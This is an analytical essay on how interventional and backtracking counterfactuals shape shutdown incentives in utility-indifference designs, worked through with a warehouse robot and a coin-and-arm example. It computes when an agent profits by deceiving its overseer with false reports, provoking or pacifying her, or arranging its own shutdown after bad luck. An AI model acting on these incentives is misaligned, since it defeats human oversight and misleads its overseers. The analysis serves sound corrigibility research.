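# Interventional and backtracking counterfactuals when shutdown is forced inside a learned world model

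## Background: forcing a shutdown that has causes

Some proposals for AI systems that people can safely switch off have the system predict what would happen if someone shut it down and what would happen if nobody did. For example, a robot might carry crates in a warehouse while an overseer watches and may order it to stop. When the order comes, the robot shuts down. The robot plans with a world model, a learned network that predicts what will happen next from past observations and the robot's action. Suppose an engineer finds the part of the model that represents "shut down" and switches it on when nobody has given an order. The model then predicts a future in which the robot stands still in the aisle, but this leaves open whether the overseer in that future ordered it to stop.

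When a robot's shutdown is forced inside a world model, the model can reasonably assume either that no shutdown order came or that one did. If no order came, the robot has stopped for no reason that anyone in the warehouse knows, and the overseer will probably walk over to see what is wrong. This is the interventional counterfactual, which describes what would have happened if an outside force had set a variable while the actual background facts stayed the same. If an order did come, the overseer must have objected to something, and the model should also predict whatever else overseers do about a robot that has misbehaved. This is the backtracking counterfactual, which describes what would have happened if the variable had differed with all causal laws intact, so that its causes must have differed too. The choice between these readings can affect how a robot treats its overseer if it chooses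 its actions by what it expects to follow from shutdown.

### World models and causal models

The robot's world model predicts the next camera image from the last few images and a command such as "turn left". To do this, it summarizes the situation in a vector of numbers called the latent state, which includes information retained or inferred about the past. When a forklift passes behind a shelf, the camera can't see it, but the latent state can still encode its position and speed, so the model can predict the forklift coming out at the other end. A rollout is a run of the model forward in time without new observations. The robot might roll out the next minute once for each of two routes and take the route with fewer predicted collisions. A latent edit is a direct change to the latent state, after which the model continues predicting on its own. If an engineer overwrites the numbers that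 encode the forklift, nothing comes out from behind the shelf in the rollout.

The numbers in a latent state have no labels. The state may well hold some trace of whether the overseer has given an order, since that is part of the remembered past, and the same numbers may help encode both the order and the shutdown that usually follows. An engineer who changes the numbers for "shut down" may therefore also change the imagined order, or may produce an imagined warehouse where the robot has stopped without an order.

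To state the difference exactly, we need a description that makes the causes explicit. The usual choice is the causal model of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) adopts. It has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and internal variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its causes. Suppose the robot has a red lamp that lights exactly when its battery is low, and a porter brings a charger whenever the lamp is lit. "Battery low" is then a background variable, and "lamp lit" and "charger arrives" are internal variables. A variable's causes are upstream of it and its effects are downstream, so the battery is upstream of the lamp and the charger is downstream.

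Someone who walks past and sees the lamp lit concludes that the battery is low. This is conditioning, which means learning a variable's value and updating beliefs about everything correlated with it, including its causes. If someone instead wires the lamp to a switch and turns it on, they learn nothing about the battery, though the porter will still come with the charger. This is a do-intervention, written do(S=1) for "set S to 1". It sets a variable by force, cutting it off from its causes, and changes only its effects. In the equations, the intervention replaces the lamp's equation with the statement that the lamp is lit and leaves the others unchanged.

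A counterfactual differs from both of these because it also takes into account what actually happened on a particular occasion. The question "Would the charger have come this morning if the lamp had been lit?" is about this morning specifically, so the answer should use whatever is known about the battery and the porter that morning.

### The firing squad

Von Kügelgen and his co-authors illustrate the two readings with an old example of Pearl's. A court decides whether to order an execution. If it does, a captain signals to two riflemen, A and B. Each fires if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if at least one fires. In fact, the court gave the order, the captain signalled, both men fired and the prisoner died. The counterfactual question is what would have happened if rifleman A had not fired.

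On the interventional reading, the prisoner is dead. The captain's signal shows that the court gave its order, and that background fact stays fixed. The intervention changes only A's equation, replacing it with the statement that A does not fire. A might have disobeyed, or the rifle might have jammed. The captain still signals and B still fires, and B's bullet is enough to kill the prisoner.

On the backtracking reading, the prisoner is alive. All the equations still hold, and they allow only two histories. Either the court gives the order, the captain signals, A and B both fire, and the prisoner dies, or none of these things happens. If A did not shoot, none of them happened, including the court's order and B's shot. Von Kügelgen and colleagues decline to call either answer correct and consider the question ambiguous until we know how A came not to shoot.

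The warehouse can have the same structure. Suppose a crate slips in front of the overseer, who orders the robot to stop, and the order also summons a repair crew. The aisle is out of use if a robot has shut down in it or a crew is working there. All of this happened yesterday, and we want to know what would have happened if the robot had not shut down.

| Firing squad | Warehouse, as it happened | Had the robot not shut down: interventional | Had the robot not shut down: backtracking |
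|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders the execution | A crate slips | The crate slipped | No crate slipped |
| Captain signals | Overseer orders a stop | The order came | No order came |
| Rifleman A fires | Robot shuts down | Robot ran on despite the order | Robot ran on |
| Rifleman B fires | Repair crew arrives | The crew came | No crew came |
| Prisoner dies | Aisle out of use | Aisle out of use | Aisle open |

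The two readings give different predictions for the aisle because of the repair crew. If the order and the slipping crate had no effects except through the robot's own shutdown, the predictions for the aisle would be the same, however much those about the overseer differed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show this in a numerical example. The two kinds of counterfactual give the same result when backtracking changes only the altered event's own background variable, but can differ when it changes a cause that has other effects. An overseer's decision is such a cause because it reflects what the overseer has seen and shapes what the overseer does next, and only some of this passes through the robot.

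Backtracking can also leave more than one lawful history to consider. The firing squad example doesn't show this because its riflemen are perfectly reliable, so there is only one lawful way for A not to shoot. A real robot might have kept running because no order came or because its radio receiver had worked loose. If the model has a background variable for the receiver, both histories obey its equations. Choosing between them or averaging over them requires a measure of how close each altered set of background facts is to the actual one. Backtracking may also have no answer. If the robot infallibly stops when ordered, no lawful history contains both the order and a running robot, whereas an intervention can always produce that combination.

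### Where the two readings come from

The two readings reflect an old puzzle about determinism. If the laws of nature and the past together fix everything that happens, then for anything to have gone differently, either the laws or the past would have had to differ. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, let the laws differ. On his account, people ordinarily hold the past fixed until shortly before the event and let a "small miracle" bring the event about. He knew that they sometimes reason the other way and let the past differ. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis called this a back-tracking argument and set it aside as the product of special contexts. Pearl later replaced the miracles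 with changes to the equations of a causal model.

Surgery and miracles sometimes change different variables, and the difference matters for shutdown. In one of his examples, Lewis asks what would have followed had President Nixon pressed the nuclear button, and suggests a miracle in which a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. If we replace Nixon and the missiles with an overseer and a stop button, Lewis's miracle changes the overseer's brain, and the overseer then presses the button. A do-intervention on the variable "button pressed" sends the button down but leaves the overseer's decision unchanged. We therefore need to specify which variable the change enters at, as well as that the past stays fixed.

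Other philosophers hold the laws fixed and let the past differ. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, argues that the past would have differed only slightly, since under the deterministic theories physicists take seriously, a lawful history can stay as close as one likes to the actual one for any finite stretch of time. Such a past could contain the same quarrel and the same order, and differ only in microscopic detail. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, think the dispute rests on a mistake, because what stays fixed depends on context, and neither the laws nor the past stays fixed in every context.

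Experiments support at least the claim that people reason in both ways. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado showed 320 people simple devices wired like the firing squad and asked what the other components would have done if one of the middle ones had behaved differently. Of the 160 who answered about that component's cause first, 36 gave the full pattern of answers that backtracking predicts and 42 gave the interventional pattern. Of the 160 who answered about its effect first, 15 gave the backtracking pattern and 68 the interventional one. About half of each group fitted neither pattern, so these results show only tendencies.

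Navarre, Quillien and colleagues reanalysed these answers in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* and found that their best-fitting model always backtracks. Where people seem not to backtrack, the model attributes the change to a cause nobody had mentioned, such as a soldier ignoring the order. A world model could similarly attribute an imagined shutdown to a loose wire. For safety, it therefore matters how far back along the causal chain the world model makes revisions, and above all whether it revises anything about the overseer.

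### Why a safe shutdown design needs a counterfactual

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) pose the shutdown problem for agents that maximise expected utility, where utility is a numerical score of how good the agent considers an outcome. They want an agent that shuts down when its programmers press a button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds other machines only if those obey the button too, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. The difficulty is deciding how much utility to assign to shutdown. If the agent values shutdown too little, it gains by disabling the button or deceiving the people who might press it. If it values shutdown too much, it gains by getting itself shut down, and if it cannot reach the button, it might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers press it.

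Utility indifference is meant to fall exactly between the two. It adds a correction term to the agent's utility on shutdown, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not shutdown comes. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a person sitting in a room, finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI that meant to defect would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI that valued its own destruction as much as a successful defection would have no reason to do so, since its plan would be simpler without that step.

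Setting the correction requires comparing two futures, only one of which happens. On the afternoon when the crate slipped, the robot shut down. Nobody observed what the rest of that afternoon would have been worth to it without the shutdown, so the design has to get the figure from a model. Under the interventional reading, the modeled afternoon includes an alarmed overseer, an order that had no effect and a crew in the aisle. Under the backtracking reading, no crate slipped and deliveries went on as usual. The second afternoon is worth more to a robot that values deliveries, so a correction based on it would be larger.

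Armstrong's original version largely avoids this trouble. The AI can be made indifferent to any chance event, but Armstrong recommends something like a quantum measurement, which then sets off the explosives with high probability. An overseer's decision has causes that a model could rewrite, and it gives information about what someone thought of the AI's conduct, while a quantum measurement does neither. Soares and colleagues, whose button is in the hands of programmers, computed the comparison by conditioning on whether the button is pressed. They found that this gave the agent new reasons to tamper with the button, and suggested that "some form of counterfactual (rather than conditional) reasoning" might fix the problem, but did not specify which form.

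A designer could follow that suggestion and have the agent compute its counterfactuals by editing a learned latent state. The designer would still need to know which of the two readings the edit computes, and what the agent could gain under each reading by manipulating the person who decides whether to shut it down.

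## A warehouse robot computed under each reading

What a robot could gain by manipulating its overseer depends on how it computes "had I not shut down". Each reading has its own three-step procedure, which we can carry out by hand in a small enough model. Von Kügelgen and colleagues apply both procedures to a model with three variables, X, Y and Z. X equals a background variable U_X, Y equals X + U_Y, and Z equals X + Y + U_Z. Before any observation, each background variable follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They then observe that X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2, and ask what X and Z would have been if Y had been 3.

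### Abduction, action, prediction

The interventional method starts with abduction, which infers the background variables from what actually happened. Here the facts uniquely determine that U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. The action step then replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3 and leaves the other equations alone. The prediction step solves the altered equations using the inferred background values. X is still 1, because it lies upstream of Y, and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

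Without abduction, the answer would be about occasions in general. Setting Y to 3 on an unobserved occasion gives averages of 0 for X and 3 for Z. Conditioning on Y = 3 gives averages of 1.5 for X and 4.5 for Z, since a high Y is evidence of a high X. The counterfactual gives a single value for each variable in this example only because the facts determine every background variable. Usually they don't, so abduction returns a probability distribution over backgrounds, and the prediction step runs the equations for each background and averages the results.

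### Cross-world abduction, marginalisation, prediction

The backtracking recipe keeps all three equations and gives the imagined occasion its own background variables, marked with a star. For Y* to be 3, U_X* and U_Y* must add up to 3, and infinitely many pairs do. If only U_Y* changes, from 1 to 2, X* stays at 1 and Z* is 3, as under the intervention. If only U_X* changes, X* is 2 and Z* is 4. If each rises by 0.5, X* is 1.5 and Z* is 3.5.

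The firing squad left only one lawful alternative, but here we need some way to rank them.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues do this with a backtracking conditional, P_B(u*|u). For each actual background u, it assigns a probability to every alternative background u*. The modeller chooses this conditional before looking at any facts.

1. Cross-world abduction: give each pair (u, u*) the weight P(u) × P_B(u*|u). Discard every pair in which u fails to reproduce the facts or u* fails to make the supposition true, and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.
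2. Marginalisation: for each u*, add up the weights over all u. This leaves a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds alone.
3. Prediction: run the unchanged equations from each u* and average the results using those probabilities.

*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) takes these steps over to deep networks.

In the chain of three numbers, suppose the backtracking conditional is a bell curve centred on the actual background. The average of X* is then 1 + r/(1 + r), where r is the variance of U_X* divided by the variance of U_Y*. Equal variances give 1.5. The average is close to 1, the interventional answer, if U_X* has a much smaller variance than U_Y*, and close to 2 if U_Y* has the much smaller variance. The equations and facts are the same in all these cases, so the difference comes entirely from the modeller's view of which background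 variable could more easily have been different.

### How much depends on the backtracking conditional

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest some requirements for a sensible conditional. For instance, each background should be its own most probable alternative, and a move from background u to u* should be as probable as the move back. Many conditionals satisfy both requirements.

Records of actual events do not generally determine how to pair an actual background with an imagined one either, as De Aguas and Jullum (2026) point out in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*. To measure how much the pairing matters, they fitted a causal model to a standard dataset on income and took 200 people whom a classifier had placed below $50,000 a year. They then let only the background variable behind education differ and computed the probability that the classifier would place each person above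 $50,000. This probability averaged 7.6% when the imagined value was independent of the actual one, and 3.2% when the two were strongly correlated.

Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, ran a similar test on two small synthetic models. When they raised the parameter that sets the scale of a bell-shaped conditional a hundredfold and changed nothing else, the distance between actual and imagined backgrounds fell from 2.57 to 0.15 in one model and from 2.21 to 0.07 in the other. They propose dropping the freely chosen conditional and moving each actual background to the nearest lawful alternative. The modeller still has to make choices. In one of their examples, the nearest alternatives gave two outcomes with equal probability, and only one remained when they also required the imagined background variables to be independent of each other.

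Backtracking becomes ordinary conditioning on the supposition when P_B(u*|u) = P(u*), so that the imagined background has the same probabilities whatever actually happened. The weight of a pair is then P(u) × P(u*). The facts restrict only u and the supposition restricts only u*, so summing over u multiplies the weight of every u* by the same constant, which rescaling removes. This leaves P(u*) restricted to backgrounds that make the supposition true, which is ordinary conditioning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe this choice as dismissing entirely what actually happened. In the number chain, it gives averages of 1.5 for X* and 4.5 for Z*, the same as conditioning on Y = 3 with no facts. The equal-variance bell curve gave 1.5 and 3.5. The averages for Z* differ by 1 because conditioning doesn't use the fact that U_Z was −1.

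Backtracking has an advantage for learned models. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that its answers depend only on which backgrounds lead to which outcomes, so two models that agree on this give the same answers even if their causal arrows point in opposite directions. If orders and shutdowns always occur together, a backtracking calculation gives the same result whether orders cause shutdowns or shutdowns cause orders. The result of an interventional calculation depends on the causal direction, because forcing a shutdown would produce an order only if shutdowns caused orders. A world model that has learned which events occur together, but not which ones cause the others, is therefore closer to being able to backtrack than to intervene.

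### The robot's slow days

A few yes-or-no variables are enough to model the warehouse. One day in five is slow because the aisles clog, and the robot's deliveries then score 4 instead of 10. The overseer orders a stop only on slow days, with probability q, and the robot always shuts down when ordered to. Two background variables determine everything that happens: whether the day is slow, and whether the overseer would order a stop if it were.

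The robot can't make a slow day good, but it can change q. If it sends her false delivery counts, she never notices a slow day and q is 0. If it behaves plainly, q is 0.5. If it drives alarmingly whenever the day is slow, she always orders a stop and q is 1. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives its agents a similar choice: they can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave it alone or press it. It proves, under its assumptions, that whether the agent prevents the press or presses the button itself depends on which of the two predicted outcomes it prefers. If the agent values shutdown by a counterfactual, its preference depends on how it computes that counterfactual.

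Let V be the value of "had the robot not shut down", averaged over all days. Under utility indifference, the robot keeps its score on days when it runs, and on days when it shuts down, the correction term brings its utility up to the value of the counterfactual. V is therefore the robot's overall expected utility, and the robot will choose the behaviour that makes V largest. A robot that really did run every day would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, whatever the overseer thought of it.

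Conditioning on no shutdown gives a different figure. Suppose that eighty of a hundred days are good and twenty are slow. If the robot behaves plainly, it shuts down on ten of the slow days, and the average over the remaining ninety days is (800 + 40)/90, or 9.33. If it behaves alarmingly, it shuts down on all twenty slow days, and the average over the remaining eighty is 10. If it hides slow days, it never shuts down, and the average is 8.8. In general, V is (8.8 − 0.8q)/(1 − 0.2q), where q is the probability of shutdown on a slow day. V rises with q, so the robot has an incentive to provoke the overseer.

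Provoking her removes the slow days from the sample the robot averages over, without making any of them better. The robot is managing the news. It arranges for shutdown to follow bad outcomes because its calculation then ignores those outcomes. For the same reason, an agent that Soares and colleagues describe would build a mechanical arm to press its own shutdown button when a coin lands badly.

Under the interventional reading, the slow days stay in the sample. For a shutdown day, we infer by abduction that the day was slow and that she ordered a stop. The action step then makes the robot run anyway, and the day scores 4. With plain behaviour, the robot scores 800 over the good days, 40 over the slow days without an order and 40 over the slow days with one. The average over the hundred days is 8.8 for every q, so the robot has no reason to influence her either way.

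That is weaker than a reason to be honest. If the robot loses 0.1 to the time that accurate delivery counts take, plain behaviour yields 8.7 and hiding yields 8.8, so it hides. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, find the same gap in published designs. They compare an agent that conditions on the overseer not having requested shutdown with one that evaluates its goal under a do-intervention on her request. The do-intervention gives the agent a reason to stay able to obey and conditioning does not, but neither design gives it a reason to inform her properly. Their guarantees for both assume that she is vigilant, meaning that she requests shutdown whenever her information implies that letting the agent continue would be worse.

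### When the overseer reacts to a failed order

So far, an order's only effect has been the shutdown. Suppose instead that when an order fails, the overseer walks over and cuts the power by hand, which lowers the robot's score by 3. Actual orders always work, so this happens only in the imagined history in which she gave an order and the robot kept running. That history now scores 1 instead of 4, and it accounts for a share 0.2q of all days, so V is 8.8 − 0.6q. The robot does best by hiding slow days, so that she never gives an order whose imagined failure would lower its score. A forum post, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes an AI that would psychologically manipulate people for this reason.

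The power cut plays the same part as the repair crew in the earlier example. The result also depends on which variable the intervention sets. If the intervention removed the order and let the robot run as a result, she would have no failed order to act on, and V would return to 8.8. Removing the order would not help if she cut the power because of what she had seen on the warehouse floor.

Backtracking instead rewrites the shutdown days, when the aisles were clogged and she ordered a stop. For the robot to have run with all the laws intact, either the day must have been good, or it was slow and she didn't order a stop. Let w be the weight on a good day. A shutdown day is then worth 10w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 6w. Days when the robot actually ran need no rewriting. Each shutdown day gains 6w over the interventional reading, and shutdown days are a share 0.2q of the total, so V is 8.8 + 1.2qw. The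 power cut has no effect here because she never gives an order that fails in these histories.

| How the robot computes "had I not shut down" | Hides slow days (q = 0) | Behaves plainly (q = 0.5) | Acts alarmingly (q = 1) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 8.8 | 9.33 | 10 | Provoking her |
| Interventional | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | Neither |
| Interventional, and she cuts the power after a failed order | 8.8 | 8.5 | 8.2 | Hiding slow days |
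| Backtracking, w = 1 (the day was good) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 10 | Provoking her |
| Backtracking, w = 0.5 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | Provoking her |
| Backtracking, w = 0 (she did not order it) | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | Neither |

### Who sets the weight

A designer who wants to backtrack safely would aim for w = 0, and De Aguas and Jullum offer a direct way to get it. In their version of backtracking, the modeller lists the background variables that may differ between the actual and imagined worlds, and all others keep their actual values. Then w is 1 if only the state of the aisles may differ, and 0 if only the overseer's readiness to order a stop may differ. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) similarly treats backtracking as a way to choose how much information the two worlds share. In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), counterfactuals backtrack once the background context can change.

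The list can also be too short. In the number chain, changing U_Z alone can't bring Y to 3, because Y does not depend on U_Z. The same problem arises in the warehouse at q = 1. If the overseer orders a stop on every slow day, a slow day without an order has probability zero. A conditional consistent with this probability gives that history no weight, and if the day is held fixed, there is no answer. The last figure in the bottom row is then only the limit as q approaches 1.

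The incentive returns if plausibility determines w. Von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss a conditional, proposed by the psychologists Lucas and Kemp, in which each background variable keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise takes a fresh random one. Suppose s is just below 1, so that the imagined world differs from the actual one as little as possible. Then usually only one variable changes. A fresh draw gives a good day with probability 0.8, and an overseer who lets a slow day pass with probability 1 − q. The weight w is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 1 − q). With plain behaviour, w is about 0.62 and V is 9.17. As q approaches 1, w approaches 1 and V approaches 10.

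The robot thus gains in two ways from alarming her. Shutdown days become more common, and each one is worth more, because a missing order is stronger evidence of a good day when she is more certain to order a stop on a slow day. At the other extreme, s = 0 redraws every variable and gives exactly the conditioning row of the table. Preferring small changes to the past reduces the incentive at q = 0.5 from 9.33 to 9.17 but does not remove it. To remove it, the designer has to hold the day fixed, which requires knowing where the model stores the day, and that may be hard to find in a latent state without labels.

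Backtracking does not always give the robot a reason to provoke her. Suppose the robot's radio receiver can fail, and only the receiver may differ in the imagined world. In that world, the robot kept running because it never received the order. She still gave the order, so she still walks over and cuts the power, and V is again 8.8 − 0.6q. All the causal laws hold in this history, but the robot has the same reason to hide slow days as it does under the intervention.

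A single calculation might also combine the two readings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a framework that gives each equation a switch, so that the modeller can set the probability that an imagined event came about by force. If m is the probability that the robot's running on was forced, and the penalty for the power cut is still 3, V becomes 8.8 + q(1.2w(1 − m) − 0.6m). With w = 1 and m = 2/3, the two incentives cancel exactly. With a penalty of 4, the same mixture would favour hiding. Finding no incentive in such a robot would therefore not show that its counterfactuals leave the overseer's decision unchanged.

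### Forcing the shutdown on

A planner may also need to know what would have happened if the robot had shut down. Suppose shutdown is worth 5, minus 2 if the overseer gave no order, finds the robot stopped and restarts it. Under do(S=1), the robot stops every day, whatever the overseer has decided. She has ordered a stop on a share 0.2q of days and restarts the robot on the rest, so the value is 5 − 2(1 − 0.2q), or 3 + 0.4q. This is 3 if the robot hides slow days, 3.2 if it behaves plainly and 3.4 if it acts alarmingly. A planner using this figure gains if she orders the stop, because she then doesn't restart the robot and the 2 isn't deducted.

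Conditioning on shutdown gives 5 for any q above 0, since every actual shutdown follows an order and she never restarts the robot. Backtracking also gives 5, because every lawful history with a shutdown contains an order. If the robot hides every slow day, no shutdown happens, and neither method gives a value.

The intervention still gives an answer there, but that answer requires knowing how she treats a robot that has stopped without an order, and no robot in this warehouse has ever done that. Liu and colleagues checked how often interventions lead to such situations in three synthetic models. The unchanged mechanisms could also have produced the intervention's outcome in 100% of cases in one model, 88% in another and none in the largest.

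The incentives from the two forced futures can also conflict. In one design that Carey and Everitt analyse, the agent maximises the sum of its normal goal with the shutdown request forced off and its shutdown goal with the request forced on. If the warehouse robot added its two values in the same way, but forced the shutdown itself rather than the request, it would get (8.8 − 0.6q) + (3 + 0.4q), or 11.8 − 0.2q, so it would hide slow days. If the penalty for cutting the power were 1 instead of 3, the sum would be 11.8 + 0.2q, so it would provoke the overseer. Both calculations are interventional. The robot's incentive can reverse with a change in the reading or in what the overseer does when an order fails or a robot stops without an order.

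## An indifference formula that conditions on the button

Soares and colleagues' version of utility indifference uses conditioning, the same calculation that gave the warehouse robot its strongest reason to alarm the overseer. In their model, the agent takes a first action, a1, observes whether the programmers press the shutdown button, and then takes a second action, a2. The agent knows how probable each observation is after each first action, so it can foresee that some first actions make a press more likely.

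The agent has two utility functions. U_N, used during normal operation, is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want. They want a shutdown button because they don't fully trust U_N. U_S rewards a safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues take U_S as given, although they expect it to be hard to write. For instance, an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of all its machinery as soon as someone pressed the button.

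### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

Suppose the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Let normal work be worth 10, and let the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can deceive them, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either action lowers the value of its normal work to 9. The agent's expected utility is 5 + 0.5c if it works honestly, 8.1 + 0.1c if it deceives them, and 0.9 + 0.9c if it alarms them. Deceiving them has the highest expected utility if c is below 7.75, and alarming them does if c is above 10.25.

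Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist for any action that carries a penalty and changes the chance of a press. The safe range shrinks around 10 as the penalty for manipulation falls. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025.

Even if a designer happened to choose the right value, 10, it would soon be wrong, because the value of continuing changes while the agent works. If the agent wins a lottery, it has much more to lose from shutdown and gains by preventing the button from being pressed. It gains by getting the button pressed if its plans fail.

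### The correction and what it does

Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment for shutdown depend on the first action:

- If the button stays up, U = U_N.
- If the button goes down, U = U_S + f(a1).
- The correction is f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1].

Here E[U_N | not pressed; a1] is the average of U_N over the cases in which the agent takes a1 and nobody presses the button. The correction adds this term, which is the utility the agent would expect from normal operation, and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

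The correction f(a1) depends on the agent's second action, which depends on U, which contains f(a1). This isn't circular, because f(a1) is the same for every second action and so can't affect which one the agent chooses. Once the button is down, the agent picks the second action that is best by U_S, and it shuts down. In a longer task with many observations, the designer needs a correction for every partial history.

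The effect on the first action takes only a few lines to work out.

1. If the button stays up, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | not pressed; a1].
2. If the button goes down, it is E[U_S | pressed; a1] + f(a1). The two U_S terms cancel and leave E[U_N | not pressed; a1].
3. The two cases have the same value, so the overall expectation is E[U_N | not pressed; a1], however likely a press is.

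This is their Theorem 4. The agent ranks first actions by how well normal operation goes on average in the cases where nobody presses the button. It acts like an agent that cares only about U_N and is certain that the button will stay up. In the example with deception and alarm, honest work now scores 10 and each kind of manipulation scores 9, so the agent works honestly.

### The coin and the arm

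The agent won't give up any utility to change how often the button is pressed, but it will to change the circumstances in which it is pressed. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss, which U_N values at 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can just watch the toss, in which case nothing presses the button, or it can first build a mechanical arm that presses the button only if the coin lands tails.

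If the agent watches, the button stays up after both heads and tails, and E[U_N | not pressed; a1] is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only after heads, so the average over unpressed cases is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although half of all tosses still land tails. After each tails, the agent shuts down and receives a correction that raises its expected utility to 10, the value of heads.

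Long odds make this worse. A gamble that pays 1,000 one time in a thousand and nothing otherwise is worth 1 on average. An agent whose arm presses the button after every loss would value it at 1,000 and give up a guaranteed 999 for it. An article on the wiki Arbital about Armstrong's utility indifference describes a similar failure in a related formula. In its example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if it hits. The agent then calculates as if the commitment had made the impact less likely.

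Soares and colleagues compare this to what Lewis, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), called "an irrational policy of managing the news". Lewis was criticising evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they indicate about the world, whether or not they cause it. The complaint, as Gallow explains it in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, is that the theory favours acts that bring good news even when other acts would leave the world better off.

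The comparison is slightly loose, because evidential decision theory alone would not recommend building the arm. Building it is no evidence about how the coin will land. An unpressed button on a machine with an arm attached is evidence that the coin landed heads, but the agent uses that evidence only because the correction averages over unpressed cases. A designer therefore has to change the correction itself, since changing how the agent reasons about its own actions would not remove the problem.

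### Provoking the programmers, or pacifying them

An agent that can't reach the button can get people to press it, instead of using the arm, by committing itself to something destructive whenever it has bad luck. Suppose the destruction lowers U_N by 20, and the programmers press the button in response nine times in ten. The unpressed cases are then all of the heads and a tenth of the tails, and their average U_N is (0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 20)/0.55, or 7.27, which is still better than 5.

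Adding a penalty for destruction to U_S makes no difference. If the penalty lowers the expected utility of shutdown by 100, the term subtracted in the correction also falls by 100, so the correction rises by 100 and cancels the penalty.

The agent also has a reason to interfere when the programmers tend to press after outcomes that U_N rates highly. Suppose they press after 80% of heads, because they are alarmed by what U_N counts as a success. Most unpressed cases are then tails, and the average over unpressed cases is only 1.67. If the agent can change the programmers so that heads no longer bothers them, the average goes back up to 5. If it can get them to press after every tails instead, the average reaches 10. U_N may well be wrong here and the programmers right to be alarmed, in which case the agent gains by removing the alarm that the button is meant to let them act on.

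### Replacing the condition with do

The simplest way to try the counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues suggested is to replace "not pressed" with do(not pressed) in the correction and change nothing else. When the button is forced to stay up, the arm no longer affects it, so an unpressed button is no longer evidence of heads. E[U_N | do(not pressed); a1] is 5 with or without the arm.

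The agent still gains from the arm. After heads, the arm doesn't move and the agent keeps its 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and the correction brings the agent up to 5. The average is 7.5, compared with 5 for watching. It is as if the agent could lose a bet and then exchange the loss for the average value of a new bet.

The intervention does greatly reduce the incentive to take wild gambles. The one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 is now worth 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 1, or just under 2, whereas conditioning made it worth 1,000. In general, if no outcome is worth less than 0, the agent can at most double the average value by arranging for shutdown to follow its losses.

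The agent still has reasons to manipulate people in both directions. If the programmers press after 80% of heads, it gets 10 after 20% of heads, 5 after the other 80% and 0 after tails, for an average of 3. It would gain 2 by changing the programmers so that they never react to heads. The agent with the arm is also no longer indifferent to the button, since it expects 10 if the button stays up and 5 if it goes down.

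### Keeping the coin as it fell

The averaged correction leaves out abduction, the step in which an interventional counterfactual is conditioned on what actually happened. By the time the arm moves, the coin has landed tails. Undoing the press while leaving the coin as it fell gives a world with tails and a running agent, which is worth 0. The correction then sets the agent's value after tails to 0, so the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. If building the arm reduces the agent's expected value even slightly, the agent won't build it.

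The same argument works for any first action. When the button isn't pressed, the agent gets the actual U_N, which forcing the button to stay up would not have changed. When the button is pressed, the agent gets what U_N would have been on that occasion without the press. The average over all occasions is E[U_N | do(not pressed); a1], which doesn't depend on which occasions end in a press. The correction must now depend on the observation as well as the first action, but it still doesn't depend on the second action, so it is no more circular than before.

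Some designs evaluate the agent's whole plan under do. One example is a rule by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor from the forum post *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Evaluating the plan this way also makes both actions worth 5 by U_N, because the arm no longer moves the button in any case the agent counts.

One number, h, captures the difference between the corrections. It is the probability of heads in the counterfactual world that a correction uses after the arm has pressed on tails. The arm is worth 5 + 5h and watching is always worth 5, so the agent would give up at most 5h to have the arm.

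| How the correction imagines "not pressed" after tails | h | Value of building the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on an unpressed button | 1 | 10 |
| Backtracking, if the arm never fails | 1 | 10 |
| do(not pressed), averaged over both results | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| do(not pressed), with tails held fixed | 0 | 5 |

When the arm never fails, backtracking scores as badly as conditioning, because the coin must have landed heads in any lawful history where the button is unpressed.

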